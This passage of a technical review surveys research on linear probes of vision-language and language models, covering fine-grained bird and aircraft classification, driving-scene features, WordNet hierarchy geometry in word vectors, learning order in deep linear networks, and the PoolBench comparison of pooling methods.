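The comparison is fairer when the model gets the same training as the probe. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned a vision-language model to name the categories in five datasets and compared its answers with those of a linear classifier trained on visual features. On CUB, the model was right 85.6% of the time, compared with 91.7% for the classifier. The gap was largest on aircraft (66.2% against 78.9%) and almost disappeared on Food-101 (95.3% against 95.7%). Much of LLaVA-1.5's 68-point gap on birds is therefore probably because it had not learned the names or practiced the task. Even after training, the model did not fully use the information that a linear classifier could read from the features.

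Training on other collections helps less. Kim and Ji fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 on five of their six collections and tested it on the sixth. Its score on CUB rose from 5.3% to 21.1%, but the training data included another collection of bird species, so some names may have overlapped. On iNat21 the score barely changed, from 6.8% to 7.1%. Training the model to describe an animal before naming it made a large difference only on dogs, where the model scored 36.3%, compared with 22.9% when trained on names alone.

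Some of the missing knowledge is about particular names. Yu and colleagues asked LLaVA yes-or-no questions about each bird species, and its accuracy ranged from about 30% for some species to nearly 90% for others. After fine-tuning on the same number of examples for each species, accuracy was consistently high. Yu and colleagues attribute the original unevenness to what the language model had learned from text, because the species were almost absent from the model's image-text training data.

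Newer models still do much worse on species than on broad groups, even with the same question format. InternVL3, released in 2025, had 99.8% accuracy on yes-or-no questions about CUB photographs that distinguished birds from insects. When the false options were other species of the same genus, accuracy fell to 62.5%, or 0.25 after correction for chance. Yu and colleagues found similar declines in GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The comparison does not include probes on the same models' features, so these results show only that the models answer poorly.

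*Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) summarises three studies that probed layers beyond the projector. Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that probes on the language model's last layer classified images about as well as probes on the vision encoder. Fu and colleagues (2025) found that visual information stayed accessible throughout the projector and the language model, although the models' answers were worse than their encoders' features allowed. Vompa and colleagues (2025) found that answers usually fell short of what was linearly separable in the models' own activations. Together with the FG-BMK figures, these studies point to a smaller role for the projector than the *Finer* experiment suggested in 2024.

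### How the encoder's training matters

An encoder can also fail to provide a fine distinction. Yu and colleagues used probes to compare several encoders on twelve fine-grained image collections. EVA-CLIP and InternVL, which learn partly by matching photographs with captions, did better than BEiT3, which learns by filling in hidden parts of its input, and Qwen-VL's encoder, which learns by generating text. The differences grew when they trained one probe on the categories of several collections at once, with accuracy falling by an average of 2.0 points for EVA-CLIP, 4.2 for Qwen-VL and 7.4 for BEiT3.

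Yu and colleagues conclude that contrastive training produces better fine-grained features. Their comparison doesn't isolate the training method, because the encoders also differ in training data, from 36 million image-text pairs for BEiT3 to over 2 billion for EVA-CLIP. They also count DINOv2 among the contrastive models that did well, although their description of it mentions distillation and the prediction of hidden patches. The conclusion applies at most to training that contrasts images with captions, because SimCLR, which contrasts altered copies of photographs, did poorly at distinguishing species.

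They also altered the features slightly in directions chosen to cause errors. This cut EVA-CLIP's accuracy from 93.1% to 50.8% on CIFAR-100 and from 89.0% to 24.9% on CUB, which has finer classes. A linear probe can therefore be almost as accurate on fine classes as on coarser ones, yet much easier to disrupt with small changes to the features. Accuracy on CUB fell much less, from 88.8% to 73.9%, with an encoder trained on ImageNet labels.

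### COCO supercategories and objects

In an earlier experiment, *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space* (Merullo, Castricato and colleagues, 2022) compared three frozen image encoders using both captions and probes. It connected each encoder to GPT-J, a frozen language model, and trained only a linear projector between them. Of the three encoders, CLIP had learned from captions, NFRN50 from ImageNet labels, and BEIT from unlabelled images with hidden patches. If GPT-J produced useful captions, the encoder's features already had a structure that the language model could use after a linear transformation.

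Captions for photographs of 50 kinds of animal named the right animal 59% of the time with CLIP, 43% with NFRN50 and 13% with BEIT. The animals mentioned in BEIT's captions still scored 0.89 for agreement with the true animal's properties, such as stripes or a jungle habitat, compared with 0.71 for animals picked at random. This suggests that BEIT's features contain coarse visual information but lack the distinctions that correspond to names.

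If that explanation is right, linear probes on BEIT should do nearly as well as probes on the other encoders for coarse labels and fall further behind for finer ones. Merullo and colleagues tested this on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with labels for 80 kinds of object in 12 supercategories. One probe predicted which supercategories, such as animals or vehicles, appeared in a photograph, and another predicted which objects, such as dogs or buses. BEIT did somewhat worse than NFRN50 and CLIP on both, and its disadvantage did not clearly grow with the finer labels.

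A linear probe can therefore decode object categories from BEIT's features, though less well than from those of the other encoders. This is weak evidence about finer distinctions, because COCO's finest labels are as broad as "dog" and "bird". BEIT even outscored NFRN50 on the 100 fine labels of CIFAR-100, with an average F1 score of 0.57 against 0.47. (F1 combines the share of predictions that are right with the share of true cases found.) Merullo and colleagues suspect that BEIT copes better with that dataset's very small, blurry images.

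To compare probes and captions more directly, they trained probes on captioned photographs from the same source as the projector's training data and tested them on COCO. Objects that the probes detected well usually also appeared in the captions. The comparison was inconclusive for BEIT, whose probe lost much of its accuracy on COCO.

The caption scores also include errors that are not evidence about the features. No encoder produced a caption containing "polar bear" for any polar bear photograph. But the animals named in CLIP's captions had a similarity of 0.96 out of 1 to "polar bear" in WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. Those captions probably just used the word "bear", so the features may have distinguished the species even though the captions didn't name it.

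### Distance and pooling in driving scenes

Theodoridis and colleagues tested how well small vision-language models encode what a driver needs to see. They used a driving simulator to make sets of images that differed in only one detail, such as whether a pedestrian was present or which of a truck's blinkers was on. They placed the object at distances from 5 to 50 metres, with 500 images per class at each distance. For most tasks, the test images came from a simulated town that was not in the probes' training data. The study covered five models with under 4 billion parameters, including Ovis2.5, InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-VL, one of them in two training versions.

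They compared two ways of pooling the n patch vectors v₁, …, v_n from the encoder. Average pooling gives

v = (1/n)(v₁ + v₂ + … + v_n).

Region pooling averages the left and right parts of the image separately and joins the results into one vector twice as long:

v_region = [v_left, v_right].

A simplified case shows why the choice of pooling matters. Suppose an image has only two patches, one showing a lit blinker with features a and the other an unlit blinker with features u, and neither set of features contains information about position. Averaging gives (a + u)/2 whichever blinker is on, so no probe, linear or nonlinear, can tell the two cases apart. Region pooling gives [a, u] when the left blinker is on and [u, a] when the right one is, which a linear probe can easily separate.

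The table shows chance-corrected probe accuracy for objects close to the camera. In the language model, the probes also read the vector at the final position of the question.

| Question | Encoder, average pooling | Encoder, region pooling | Later layers of the language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a pedestrian or traffic barrel present? | Near 100% | Not tested | Near 100% |
| Which truck blinker is on? | Near 0% | About 85% for Ovis2.5 and 73% for Qwen3-VL at 5 metres, lower for the others | About 90% |
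| On which side of the road is the pedestrian? | Up to about 76% | Near 100% | High |
| Is the pedestrian walking left or right? | Low | Partly readable in the middle layers, mainly in Ovis2.5 and Qwen3-VL | Low |

The blinker is the clearest example of pooling hiding a distinction. A probe on the averaged encoder features does no better than guessing at which blinker is on, but accuracy rises from about 10% to 90% within one or two middle layers of the language model. The question doesn't contain this information, so it must have come from the encoder. The language model can combine individual patches before the researchers pool them, and it represents the result in a form that a linear probe can decode.

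By contrast, region pooling recovers some information about walking direction from the encoder at close range, more for a bicycle than for a pedestrian. But the language model does not turn this information into a clear linear signal, so the main loss at close range seems to occur in the language model.

Probe accuracy also fell quickly with distance. Presence was almost perfectly decodable up to 20 metres and less so from 30 to 50 metres. Probes could decode little about the blinkers or the bicycle's direction at 20 metres or more, even with region pooling. Theodoridis and colleagues conclude that the vision encoder is the main bottleneck at long distances.

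Pooling may account for part of this decline too. At 30 metres, a pedestrian's bounding box measured 49 by 92 pixels in a 1920 by 1080 image, or about 0.2% of the image's area. If only the patches showing the pedestrian change, the average over all patches changes by about 0.2% as much as those patches do, while differences between street scenes remain as large. An object's area in the image shrinks with the square of its distance, so this signal is about 100 times weaker at 50 metres than at 5. A probe trained on 400 images per class could miss it even if the individual patches encoded the pedestrian perfectly. Region pooling would hardly help, since each region still covers a large part of the image.

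The language model's results support this explanation for presence. In Ovis2.5, chance-corrected accuracy for pedestrians at 50 metres rose by 32% between the first and last layers of the language model, so the encoder's patches must have contained more information than the probe on their average could detect. Accuracy for blinkers at 20 metres or more did not recover in this way. This is the study's best evidence that a distinction was missing from the features, but only a probe on the individual patches could confirm it.

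### Correct features, wrong answers

Theodoridis and colleagues also compared the models' answers with probes on the last layer's vector at the final position, the vector that determines the answer. They call it a perceptual failure when both the probe and the answer are wrong, and a cognitive failure when the probe is right but the answer is wrong. The most striking cognitive failure was InternVL3.5 on blinkers at 5 metres, where its answers were close to guessing while the probe was nearly perfect. Large gaps between probe and answers were also common for counting barrels and for the direction of a bicycle. Ovis2.5 had the fewest such gaps.

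The mathematics of the last layer helps to explain how this can happen. Let h be the final vector, and let u_L and u_R be the weights with which the model scores the words "Left" and "Right". The model prefers "Left" when

(u_L − u_R) · h > 0.

The model's choice between two answer words is itself a linear probe, but its direction comes from the model's training on language and its threshold is fixed at zero. A researcher's probe can use any direction and threshold that fit the labelled images. When the researcher's probe succeeds and the model's answer fails, the two classes may be separated along a direction that the answer words do not use. The direction may also be right and the threshold wrong, so that the model answers "Left" almost every time. A wrong threshold would be much easier to correct, but the gap in accuracy alone is not enough to tell which problem is present.

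These probes seem to have learned more than quirks of the simulator. On real street photographs with pedestrians about 5 metres away, probes trained on simulated images detected presence with 82% to 98% accuracy. Counting was less consistent, at 62% to 90%, with only 52 photographs. The researchers also added the probes' directions to the models' activations. This could remove a person from a model's description or change the left blinker to the right one, while leaving most of the description intact. These directions can therefore affect the models' answers, even though the models do not always use them well. Walking direction was the exception, as its probes had been weak and adding their directions did not have the expected effect.

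## The WordNet hierarchy in word vectors and language models

WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning, places nouns in a tree of "is a" relations, in which a bird is an animal and an animal is an organism. Word vectors learned from text reproduce part of this tree. Within a branch of related words, the vectors vary most along directions that separate broad groups, such as animals and plants, and less along directions that separate narrower groups, such as birds and fish. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) traces this pattern to simple statistics about which words occur near each other.

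The order alone is not enough to explain why linear probes do worse on fine concepts, because a fine distinction can separate its classes as widely as a broad one, even if it accounts for less of the total variation.

### Co-occurrence and distance in the tree

Word2vec, a method from 2013, learns a vector for each word from pairs of words that occur close together in text. Nava and Wyart describe each pair of words i and j by

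M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / (½(P_ij + P_i P_j)),

where P_ij is the probability that a pair of neighbouring words consists of i and j, and P_i and P_j are the frequencies of the two words. M_ij is 0 if the words occur together as often as chance predicts, and it ranges from −2 to 2. Earlier work showed that word2vec approximately learns vectors whose dot products reproduce M, so the pattern in M determines how the vectors are arranged.

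Nava and Wyart assume that M_ij depends only on the number of steps between the two words in WordNet and falls as that number grows. They checked this on English Wikipedia by counting pairs up to 16 words apart, with more weight on closer pairs. They sampled 5,000 pairs at each distance from 0 to 6 steps, and the average of M_ij followed the curve

f(d) = 1.967 · e^(−1.235d),

which falls by 71% with each step. The fitted value is 0.57 for words one step apart, which corresponds to occurring together about 1.8 times as often as chance predicts. At two steps it is 0.17, or about 1.2 times. Words that are close in the tree also tend to share a more specific superclass, but the decline remained when Nava and Wyart compared only pairs whose lowest common superclass was at the same depth.

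### A tree with four leaves

A small example shows how tree distance produces the coarse-to-fine order. Take four words in two branches, bird and fish under animal, and tree and flower under plant. Give each word a similarity of 1 to itself, 0.5 to its sibling and 0.25 to its two cousins:

| | Bird | Fish | Tree | Flower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Fish | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
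| Tree | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Flower | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |

An eigenvector of this matrix is a set of weights on the four words that the matrix only rescales, and the eigenvalue is the scale factor. Equal weights on all four words give an eigenvalue of 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 2. Weights of +1 on the animals and −1 on the plants give 1 + 0.5 − 0.25 − 0.25 = 1. Weights of +1 on bird and −1 on fish give 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and so does the contrast between tree and flower. The broad split has a larger eigenvalue than the narrow ones because siblings have the same weight in it, so their similarity is added.

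Scaling each eigenvector to length 1 and multiplying it by the square root of its eigenvalue gives the four words vectors whose dot products exactly equal the similarities above.

| Word | Shared component | Animal or plant | Bird or fish | Tree or flower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 0.71 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Fish | 0.71 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Tree | 0.71 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Flower | 0.71 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
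| Eigenvalue | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Nava and Wyart prove that the same order holds for larger trees in which every branching point has the same number of branches. If similarity is positive and falls with distance, the leading eigenvector gives all words the same sign. The main contrast at the top of the tree has an eigenvalue at least as large as those of the main contrasts one level down, and so on to the bottom. The proof relies on symmetry: swapping two sibling branches doesn't change any distances, so each eigenvector can be chosen to describe either depth in the tree or the split at a single branching point. Real WordNet branches differ in size and shape, so the result can hold only approximately for them.

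### What a labelled probe sees

In the table of vectors, bird and fish differ only in the third component, by 1.0. The average of the two animals and the average of the two plants differ only in the second, also by 1.0. The narrow and broad splits are therefore equally wide, but the broad split has twice the eigenvalue because it moves four words away from the centre, while each narrow split moves two.

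Suppose examples of each word scatter around its vector with a standard deviation of 0.25 in every direction. The best probe for telling bird from fish and the best probe for telling animal from plant are then both right 97.7% of the time. Under Nava and Wyart's fitted curve, the narrow distinction is more widely separated than the broad one. On a seven-word tree with organism at the top, plant and animal below it, and the same four leaves, the curve gives leading eigenvalues of about 3.5, 2.7, 1.8 and 1.8, in the expected order. But bird and fish are 1.90 apart, while the averages of the animal and plant branches are only 1.34 apart.

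For a probe to fail on the fine distinction, something else has to go wrong. The coarse-to-fine order makes four such problems more likely.

Truncating the four-word example to its top two components gives bird and fish the same vector, (0.71, 0.5), so no probe of any kind can separate them. Word2vec vectors are also truncated, because their number of dimensions determines how many eigenvectors they include.

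**Strong regularisation.** Ridge regression fits the labels by least squares and adds a penalty of ρ times the squared length of the weight vector. The penalty multiplies the fit along each component by λ/(λ + ρ), where λ is the component's eigenvalue in the training data. With ρ = 10 and the four words as training data, the fit keeps 9% of the animal-or-plant component and 5% of the bird-or-fish component. The probe would still classify every word correctly in this noise-free example. In noisy data, the labels can correlate by chance with a high-variance direction. The penalty shrinks this chance correlation less than the real signal in a low-variance direction, so the chance correlation can outweigh the signal.

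Unsupervised methods have no labels to specify which distinctions to find, so they usually start with those that account for the most variation. K-means with two clusters would divide the four words into animals and plants, because this gives the smallest total squared distance between the words and their cluster centres. That total is 1.0, compared with 1.5 for grouping bird with tree and fish with flower, and 1.33 for putting one word in its own cluster. To find the narrow distinction, a researcher would have to use more clusters or search within one branch, as Yang and colleagues did when they clustered each merged CIFAR-10 pair separately.

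**Interrupted training** may leave a network's narrow distinctions weak, because the network may learn broad ones first. This is the only one of the four problems that arises in the network rather than in how a researcher analyses its features. For a simple type of network, the problem has an exact mathematical solution.

### The order in which a deep linear network learns

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, studied a network with two weight matrices and no nonlinear steps. Its input x identifies an item, such as a canary, and its output predicts the item's properties, such as whether it can fly. A single matrix could compute the same prediction, W₂W₁x, but using two changes how the network learns.

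The theory splits the correlations between items and properties into separate patterns with a singular value decomposition. Each pattern links a contrast among items to a contrast among properties. For example, one pattern links the difference between animals and plants to the ability to move. Its singular value s measures how much of the training data it explains. If the weights start out small and random and the inputs are uncorrelated, the network learns each pattern independently, and its strength at time t is

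a(t) = s·e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀),

where a₀ is its starting strength and τ is a constant that depends on the learning rate and the number of examples. The strength stays near zero for a while, rises quickly and levels off at s. The time it takes to come within a small amount ε of s, starting from ε, is about

t = (τ/s) · ln(s/ε).

Apart from the logarithm, learning time is inversely proportional to the singular value, so a distinction with a tenth of the singular value takes roughly ten times as long to learn. In a network with one weight matrix, the time is τ · ln(s/ε), and all distinctions are learned at about the same time. The deeper network behaves differently because each matrix learns at a rate proportional to the strength of the other, so a strong pattern speeds up its own learning.

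In the four-word example, if the words' properties produce the similarities above, the singular values are the square roots of the eigenvalues: 1.41 for the shared pattern, 1 for the broad split and 0.71 for each narrow split. If each split starts at a strength of 0.001 and training stops at t = 4τ, the two-matrix network reaches 75% of the final strength for animal or plant, but only 29% for bird or fish. A one-matrix network would reach 98% for both.

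Probing the hidden layer of the interrupted network would be easier than these percentages suggest, because distances in that layer grow with the square root of a(t). The distance between bird and fish is already 54% of its final value, and the distance between the average animal and the average plant is at 87%.

The network can give wrong answers during this stage. In an example by Saxe and colleagues, the network's output for "a salmon can fly" rises and then falls. The patterns learned early link flying to animals in general, and a later pattern that separates birds from fish corrects the mistake. If training stopped in between, the network would still assign the salmon some of the properties of a bird.

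Slow learning is different from the outcome in Hong and colleagues' model of training on broad labels, where the response to subclass features stays weak however long training lasts within the theorem's limits. In the deep linear network, every distinction with a nonzero singular value eventually reaches full strength. But if the data are noisy, the network may not find a small category at all. Saxe and colleagues considered a category of K_o items that share K_f properties, among N_o items and N_f properties in total. They define its coherence as

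C = [(p − q)² / (q(1 − q))] · K_o K_f / √(N_o N_f),

where p is the probability that an item in the category has one of the category's properties and q is the background probability of any property. If C is 1 or less, the patterns the network learns are unrelated to the category. With 1,000 items, 1,600 properties and a value of 1 for the factor in square brackets, a category of 40 items and 40 properties has a coherence of 1.26, so the network can learn it. A subclass with half as many items and the same number of distinctive properties has a coherence of 0.63 and is lost in the noise.

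The coarse-to-fine order also depends on the data. If siblings in the four-word example have similarity r and cousins have similarity c, the broad split has an eigenvalue of 1 + r − 2c and each narrow split has an eigenvalue of 1 − r. The broad split therefore comes first only when siblings are more alike than cousins. Saxe and colleagues use a similar case to explain why people often learn names at a middle level, such as "bird", before "animal" or "robin". If categories at that level are very different from one another, their singular values can exceed those of the broader categories.

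These solutions are exact only for linear networks. Saxe and colleagues compared them with an earlier simulation of a nonlinear network trained on animals and plants, which had learned in the same order. It first separated animals from plants, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally individual items. Neither network is close in size or design to a language model, so the formula for learning time gives a reason to expect the same order in language models but can't predict how far a particular distinction has developed.

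### Tests on word2vec and Gemma 2B

Nava and Wyart tested the predicted order of eigenvectors on 11,735 nouns, each with a single assigned meaning. They computed word2vec-style vectors directly from the Wikipedia counts and kept the top 2,048 components. They also used the unembedding vectors of Gemma 2B, a Google language model with 2 billion parameters. The model has one such vector of 2,048 numbers for each token in its vocabulary and uses these vectors to score possible next tokens.

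From WordNet they sampled trees of 15 words, with one word at the top and two branches at every branching point, so that the levels have 1, 2, 4 and 8 words. Only 21 words could serve as the top of such a tree, and they sampled up to 5,000 trees for each. For every tree they compared the top k eigenvectors of the real similarity matrix with the top k predicted from tree distance:

g(k) = (1/k) · ‖U_kᵀV_k‖².

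The columns of U_k and V_k are the two sets of eigenvectors, and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The score is 1 if both sets span the same space and averages k/15 if one of them is random. The score compares whole spaces because, in theory, several splits at the same level have equal eigenvalues, so any mixture of their eigenvectors is also an eigenvector.

Both the word2vec-style vectors and Gemma's unembedding vectors matched the prediction substantially better than two baselines. For the first baseline, the researchers shuffled vectors across the vocabulary. For the second, they shuffled only the tree positions of the same 15 vectors, so a high score required each word to be in the right place. Smaller trees of 7 words allowed more top words, 144 in total, and most of them still beat the second baseline. Replacing the exponential curve with a power law did not change the overall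 result.

The words in these tests favoured the prediction, because they had to have a fairly clear meaning and fit a perfectly regular tree. The tests also used the vectors for output words, while probes usually read the activations that a model computes from its input. Nava and Wyart tested such activations by giving single words to Gemma 2B and Llama 3.2 1B and reading the middle layer. The match with the prediction was still above the baselines but much weaker than for the word vectors. The coarse-to-fine order is therefore well supported for word vectors but only weakly supported for the features that most language-model probes use, although a single word without a sentence may not reveal much of what a middle layer encodes.

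### Subclasses as refinements at right angles

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, derive a geometry for hierarchies from what a concept vector should do. A language model's final layer produces a vector ℓ for the text so far, and the probability of the next token y is proportional to e^(ℓ · g(y)), where g(y) is the token's unembedding vector. Suppose that adding a vector v_animal to ℓ should make animal words more likely without changing anything else. The derivation then takes three steps:

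1. The log of the odds of "dog" against "cat" is ℓ · (g(dog) − g(cat)). Adding v_animal changes it by v_animal · (g(dog) − g(cat)).
2. Making the text more about animals should not favour dogs over cats, so this change has to be zero. Every animal word therefore has the same dot product with v_animal. With a suitable choice of origin, every other word has a dot product of zero.
3. Birds and mammals are both animals, so replacing one with the other should not change how strongly the text is about animals. The difference v_bird − v_mammal is therefore at right angles to v_animal.

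By the same reasoning, v_mammal − v_animal is perpendicular to v_animal. A subclass vector is therefore the superclass vector plus a perpendicular refinement. The same holds in the four-word example, where the average of bird and fish is (0.71, 0.5, 0, 0) and bird differs from it by (0, 0, 0.5, 0).

If this account is right, a probe for a broad concept is useless for detecting a finer one, and a researcher has to train a new probe for each subclass. But the account doesn't imply that the new probe will fail, because the right angle doesn't determine the length of the refinement.

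Park and colleagues tested the theory on Gemma-2B and LLaMA-3-8B with 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories from WordNet. They estimated each category's concept vector from 70% of its words, by looking for a direction along which those words have large and similar dot products, and then measured the other 30%. In theory, the dot product of a word with the concept vector, divided by the vector's squared length, is 1 for members of the category and 0 for other words. In Gemma-2B, this ratio was near 1 on average for the held-out words and near 0 for random words. When the researchers shuffled the unembedding vectors among the words, the ratio for the held-out words also fell to near 0.

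This is good evidence that many WordNet categories are linearly decodable from word vectors, but the test excluded the most specific ones, such as gulls, because every category had to contain at least 50 words from Gemma's vocabulary. The word lists also included plurals and capitalised forms, so a held-out word could be a variant of a training word, which would make the test easier.

### How much the right angles prove

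*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique of this work, argues that the right angles are almost unavoidable. It repeats the analysis with categories of unrelated words, such as "toaster", "penguin" and "submarine", and finds the same pattern. Joy and sadness were also roughly at right angles, although opposites should point in opposite directions. Random, untrained unembedding vectors gave the same result.

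One reason is that unrelated vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions has a standard deviation of about 1/√d, or 0.022 for Gemma's 2,048 dimensions. Park and colleagues also whiten the vectors before the analysis, rescaling them so that the vocabulary varies equally in all directions, which brings unrelated vectors even closer to perpendicular.

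The pattern between a category and its members follows from simple algebra. For any two vectors u and v of equal length, (u + v) · (u − v) = ‖u‖² − ‖v‖² = 0. The average of u and v is half their sum, so it is perpendicular to their difference. This holds for related words such as "bird" and "fish" and for unrelated words such as "toaster" and "penguin".

The critique weakens the evidence from right angles much more than the evidence from held-out words. There is no reason to expect held-out words from a random category to have a dot product near 1, and with the shuffled vectors they did not. A linear probe can therefore generalise to new members of a WordNet category even though the angles between concept vectors are weak evidence about the category.

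### Where Nava and Wyart differ from Park and colleagues

Nava and Wyart agree with Park and colleagues that the hierarchy is present in Gemma's vectors and that refinements are close to perpendicular to their superclass, but they disagree about the cause. In Park and colleagues' theory, the right angles follow from the requirement that a concept vector change only its own concept. Nava and Wyart argue that word co-occurrence is enough to produce them. To test this, they built artificial vectors from the fitted distance curve alone, without a language model, and applied Park and colleagues' method of estimating concept vectors. The cosine between superclass and refinement was again close to zero.

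It was not exactly zero, even though the artificial vectors contained no noise. Park and colleagues' theory treats exact right angles as the ideal and deviations as imperfections in a trained model, whereas Nava and Wyart's theory predicts approximate right angles from the statistics of text. Their theory also predicts that broad splits come before narrow ones, both in language models and in much simpler word vectors. This prediction is less likely to hold by chance, because random vectors have no preferred order of splits and shuffling the words within a tree lowered the match.

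The cosine test is less demanding. As a baseline, Nava and Wyart replaced each true superclass with a randomly chosen concept, and the cosines moved well away from zero. But two unrelated, perpendicular concept vectors of equal length would give a cosine of −0.71, so the baseline mainly shows that a subclass vector shares a component with its own superclass. Some shared component is expected whatever the model has learned, because the two sets of words overlap by definition.

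Park and colleagues also report that adding a vector for a broad contrast, such as plant to animal, changed the odds between words on either side of that contrast but left the odds within a narrower contrast almost unchanged. Adding a vector at the final layer changes the log-odds between two words by a fixed dot product, regardless of the input text, so the experiment measures the angles between word vectors again. It can't show whether the model needs this geometry for its predictions or inherited it from co-occurrence. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to intervene at earlier layers, where later computation can respond to the change, but Nava and Wyart found the hierarchy much harder to see in those layers.

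## Text concepts that linear probes miss, and whether stronger probes recover them

Nava and Wyart found the WordNet hierarchy clearly in word vectors but only faintly in the middle layers of language models, where researchers place many of their probes. Those layers might still encode a fine concept in a form that needs a more flexible probe, such as an MLP. In a small classifier built as a puzzle, an MLP recovers a concept that no linear probe can detect. On large language models, flexible probes have seldom done much better than linear ones, and a low score can depend more on how the researcher combined the tokens or chose the negative examples than on the type of probe.

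### A feature stored as a magnitude

BlueDot, an organisation that runs courses on AI safety, set a puzzle about a small text classifier. A ready-made encoder turns each text into 384 numbers, and a five-layer MLP uses them to predict eight yes-or-no properties, such as whether the text mentions food, a colour or a country. The classifier's accuracy is above 95% on each property. A linear probe on the 64 features after the MLP's second layer detects seven of the eight properties with an AUROC of at least 0.995. For "country", its AUROC is 0.487, no better than guessing, while an MLP probe on the same features reaches 0.987.

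The network represents whether a text mentions a country along nearly the same direction as whether it mentions food. Texts that mention food lie on the positive side of zero, and other texts lie on the negative side. Texts that mention a country lie close to zero, and texts that mention no country lie far from it on either side. Four idealised texts illustrate this, where x is a text's position along the direction.

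| Text | x | Food? | Country? | 5 − x² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "We had soup" | 3 | Yes | No | −4 |
| "They eat soup in Peru" | 1 | Yes | Yes | 4 |
| "She flew to Peru" | −1 | No | Yes | 4 |
| "The bus was late" | −3 | No | No | −4 |

A linear probe can detect food from the sign of x, but it cannot separate the two country texts, at x = −1 and 1, from the other two, at x = −3 and 3. The probe scores each text as wx + b and accepts it if the score is positive. Accepting both country texts requires w + b > 0 and −w + b > 0, which add up to b > 0. Rejecting the other two requires 3w + b ≤ 0 and −3w + b ≤ 0, which add up to b ≤ 0. No w and b meet all four conditions, so a linear probe classifies at most three texts correctly. A probe that also receives x² as an input can classify all four correctly with the rule 5 − x² > 0.

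In BlueDot's classifier, the squared position along the food direction predicts country with an AUROC of 0.976. The test texts contained the four combinations of food and country in almost equal numbers, so a correlation between the two labels does not explain this result.

Other simple rules do worse. Assigning each text to the nearer class average, which is a linear rule, is right 49.5% of the time. The length of the feature vector, a nonlinear quantity, gives an AUROC of 0.79. A general quadratic probe doesn't require guessing the right rule, but it needs a weight for every square and every product of two features, which adds 2,080 weights for 64 features and about 8.4 million for the 4,096 features of Llama-3.1-8B. Compressing the features first reduces this number, and in the puzzle a quadratic probe on the eight main directions of variation still scored 0.973. In a language model, the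 same compression could discard a narrow distinction, as truncation did in the four-word tree.

The puzzle shows that a network can store a concept this way, but not that language models often do. Researchers can also train a network to encode a concept this way. In a second version of the classifier, trained to prevent a linear probe from detecting country, the linear probe scored 0.52 and an MLP scored 0.97.

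### Features with more than one dimension

Language models represent some concepts using more than one direction. In *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (2024), Engels, Michaud and colleagues looked for features that occupy several dimensions and don't split into independent one-dimensional parts. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, they found the days of the week and the months of the year arranged in circles. When they changed the position on the circle inside Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, the models' answers to questions such as which day comes two days after Monday also changed.

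A linear probe can pick out one label on a circle, but it has less room for noise as the labels become finer. If the seven days are spaced evenly on a circle of radius 1, a unit weight vector that points at Monday gives Monday a score of 1 and its two neighbours a score of cos(360°/7) = 0.62. A threshold of 0.81 then picks out Monday with a margin of 0.19 on each side. With twelve months on the same circle, the neighbours score 0.87 and the best margin is 0.07. The margin is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the number of labels.

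Training one probe on all seven labels helps. Its boundaries can run halfway between each pair of neighbouring days, which leaves 0.43 around each day instead of 0.19 (and 0.26 around each month). More generally, a linear probe with one weight vector per class can assign an input x to the nearest of several centres p_k by choosing the class with the highest

p_k · x − ½‖p_k‖².

This is minus half the squared distance from x to p_k, apart from a term that is the same for every class. The same method would recover country in the puzzle. If the training labels divided the texts into far left, near zero and far right, a three-way linear probe could use centres at −3, 0 and 3, and "near zero" would mean "country". The two-way labels put both outer groups in one class, and no single threshold can separate that class from the texts near zero.

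Even when the days of the week lie in order on a perfect circle, a yes-or-no linear probe on the circle's two dimensions can only separate one arc from the rest, because its boundary is a straight line. It can separate the weekend from the working week, but not Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the other days.

### PoolBench

The largest comparison of fine and coarse text concepts covered here uses whole passages. A language model produces a feature vector for every token (a word or part of a word), so a researcher has to pool these vectors into one before training an ordinary probe on the passage. *POOLBENCH* (Agarwal, 2026) compares 19 pooling methods on 17 concepts in three models, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. The 37,693 passages come from public datasets, and most are 300 to 500 tokens long. Each concept has about 700 positive and 700 negative passages for training and cross-validation.

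The 19 pooling methods include taking the last token, averaging the last 4, 8 or 16 tokens, averaging all tokens, and averaging only content words or only named entities. Others weight tokens by how much attention they receive in the model or by how rare they are. One method gives the same result as averaging all tokens because its grammar parser failed on every passage.

Six concepts, including academic tone, bureaucratic language and code documentation, can be detected almost perfectly with most methods. Five others score around 0.4 on average across models and methods: causation (0.39), hedging, contrast, legal formality and negation. The table gives examples from Llama-3.1-8B.

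| Concept | Negative examples | Last 4 tokens | Average of four quarters | All tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic tone | Reddit posts | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Deference | Neutral or impolite messages from the same dataset | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Conditionality | The same passages without "if" and similar markers | 0.75 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Causation | The same passages without explicit causal connectives | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.41 |

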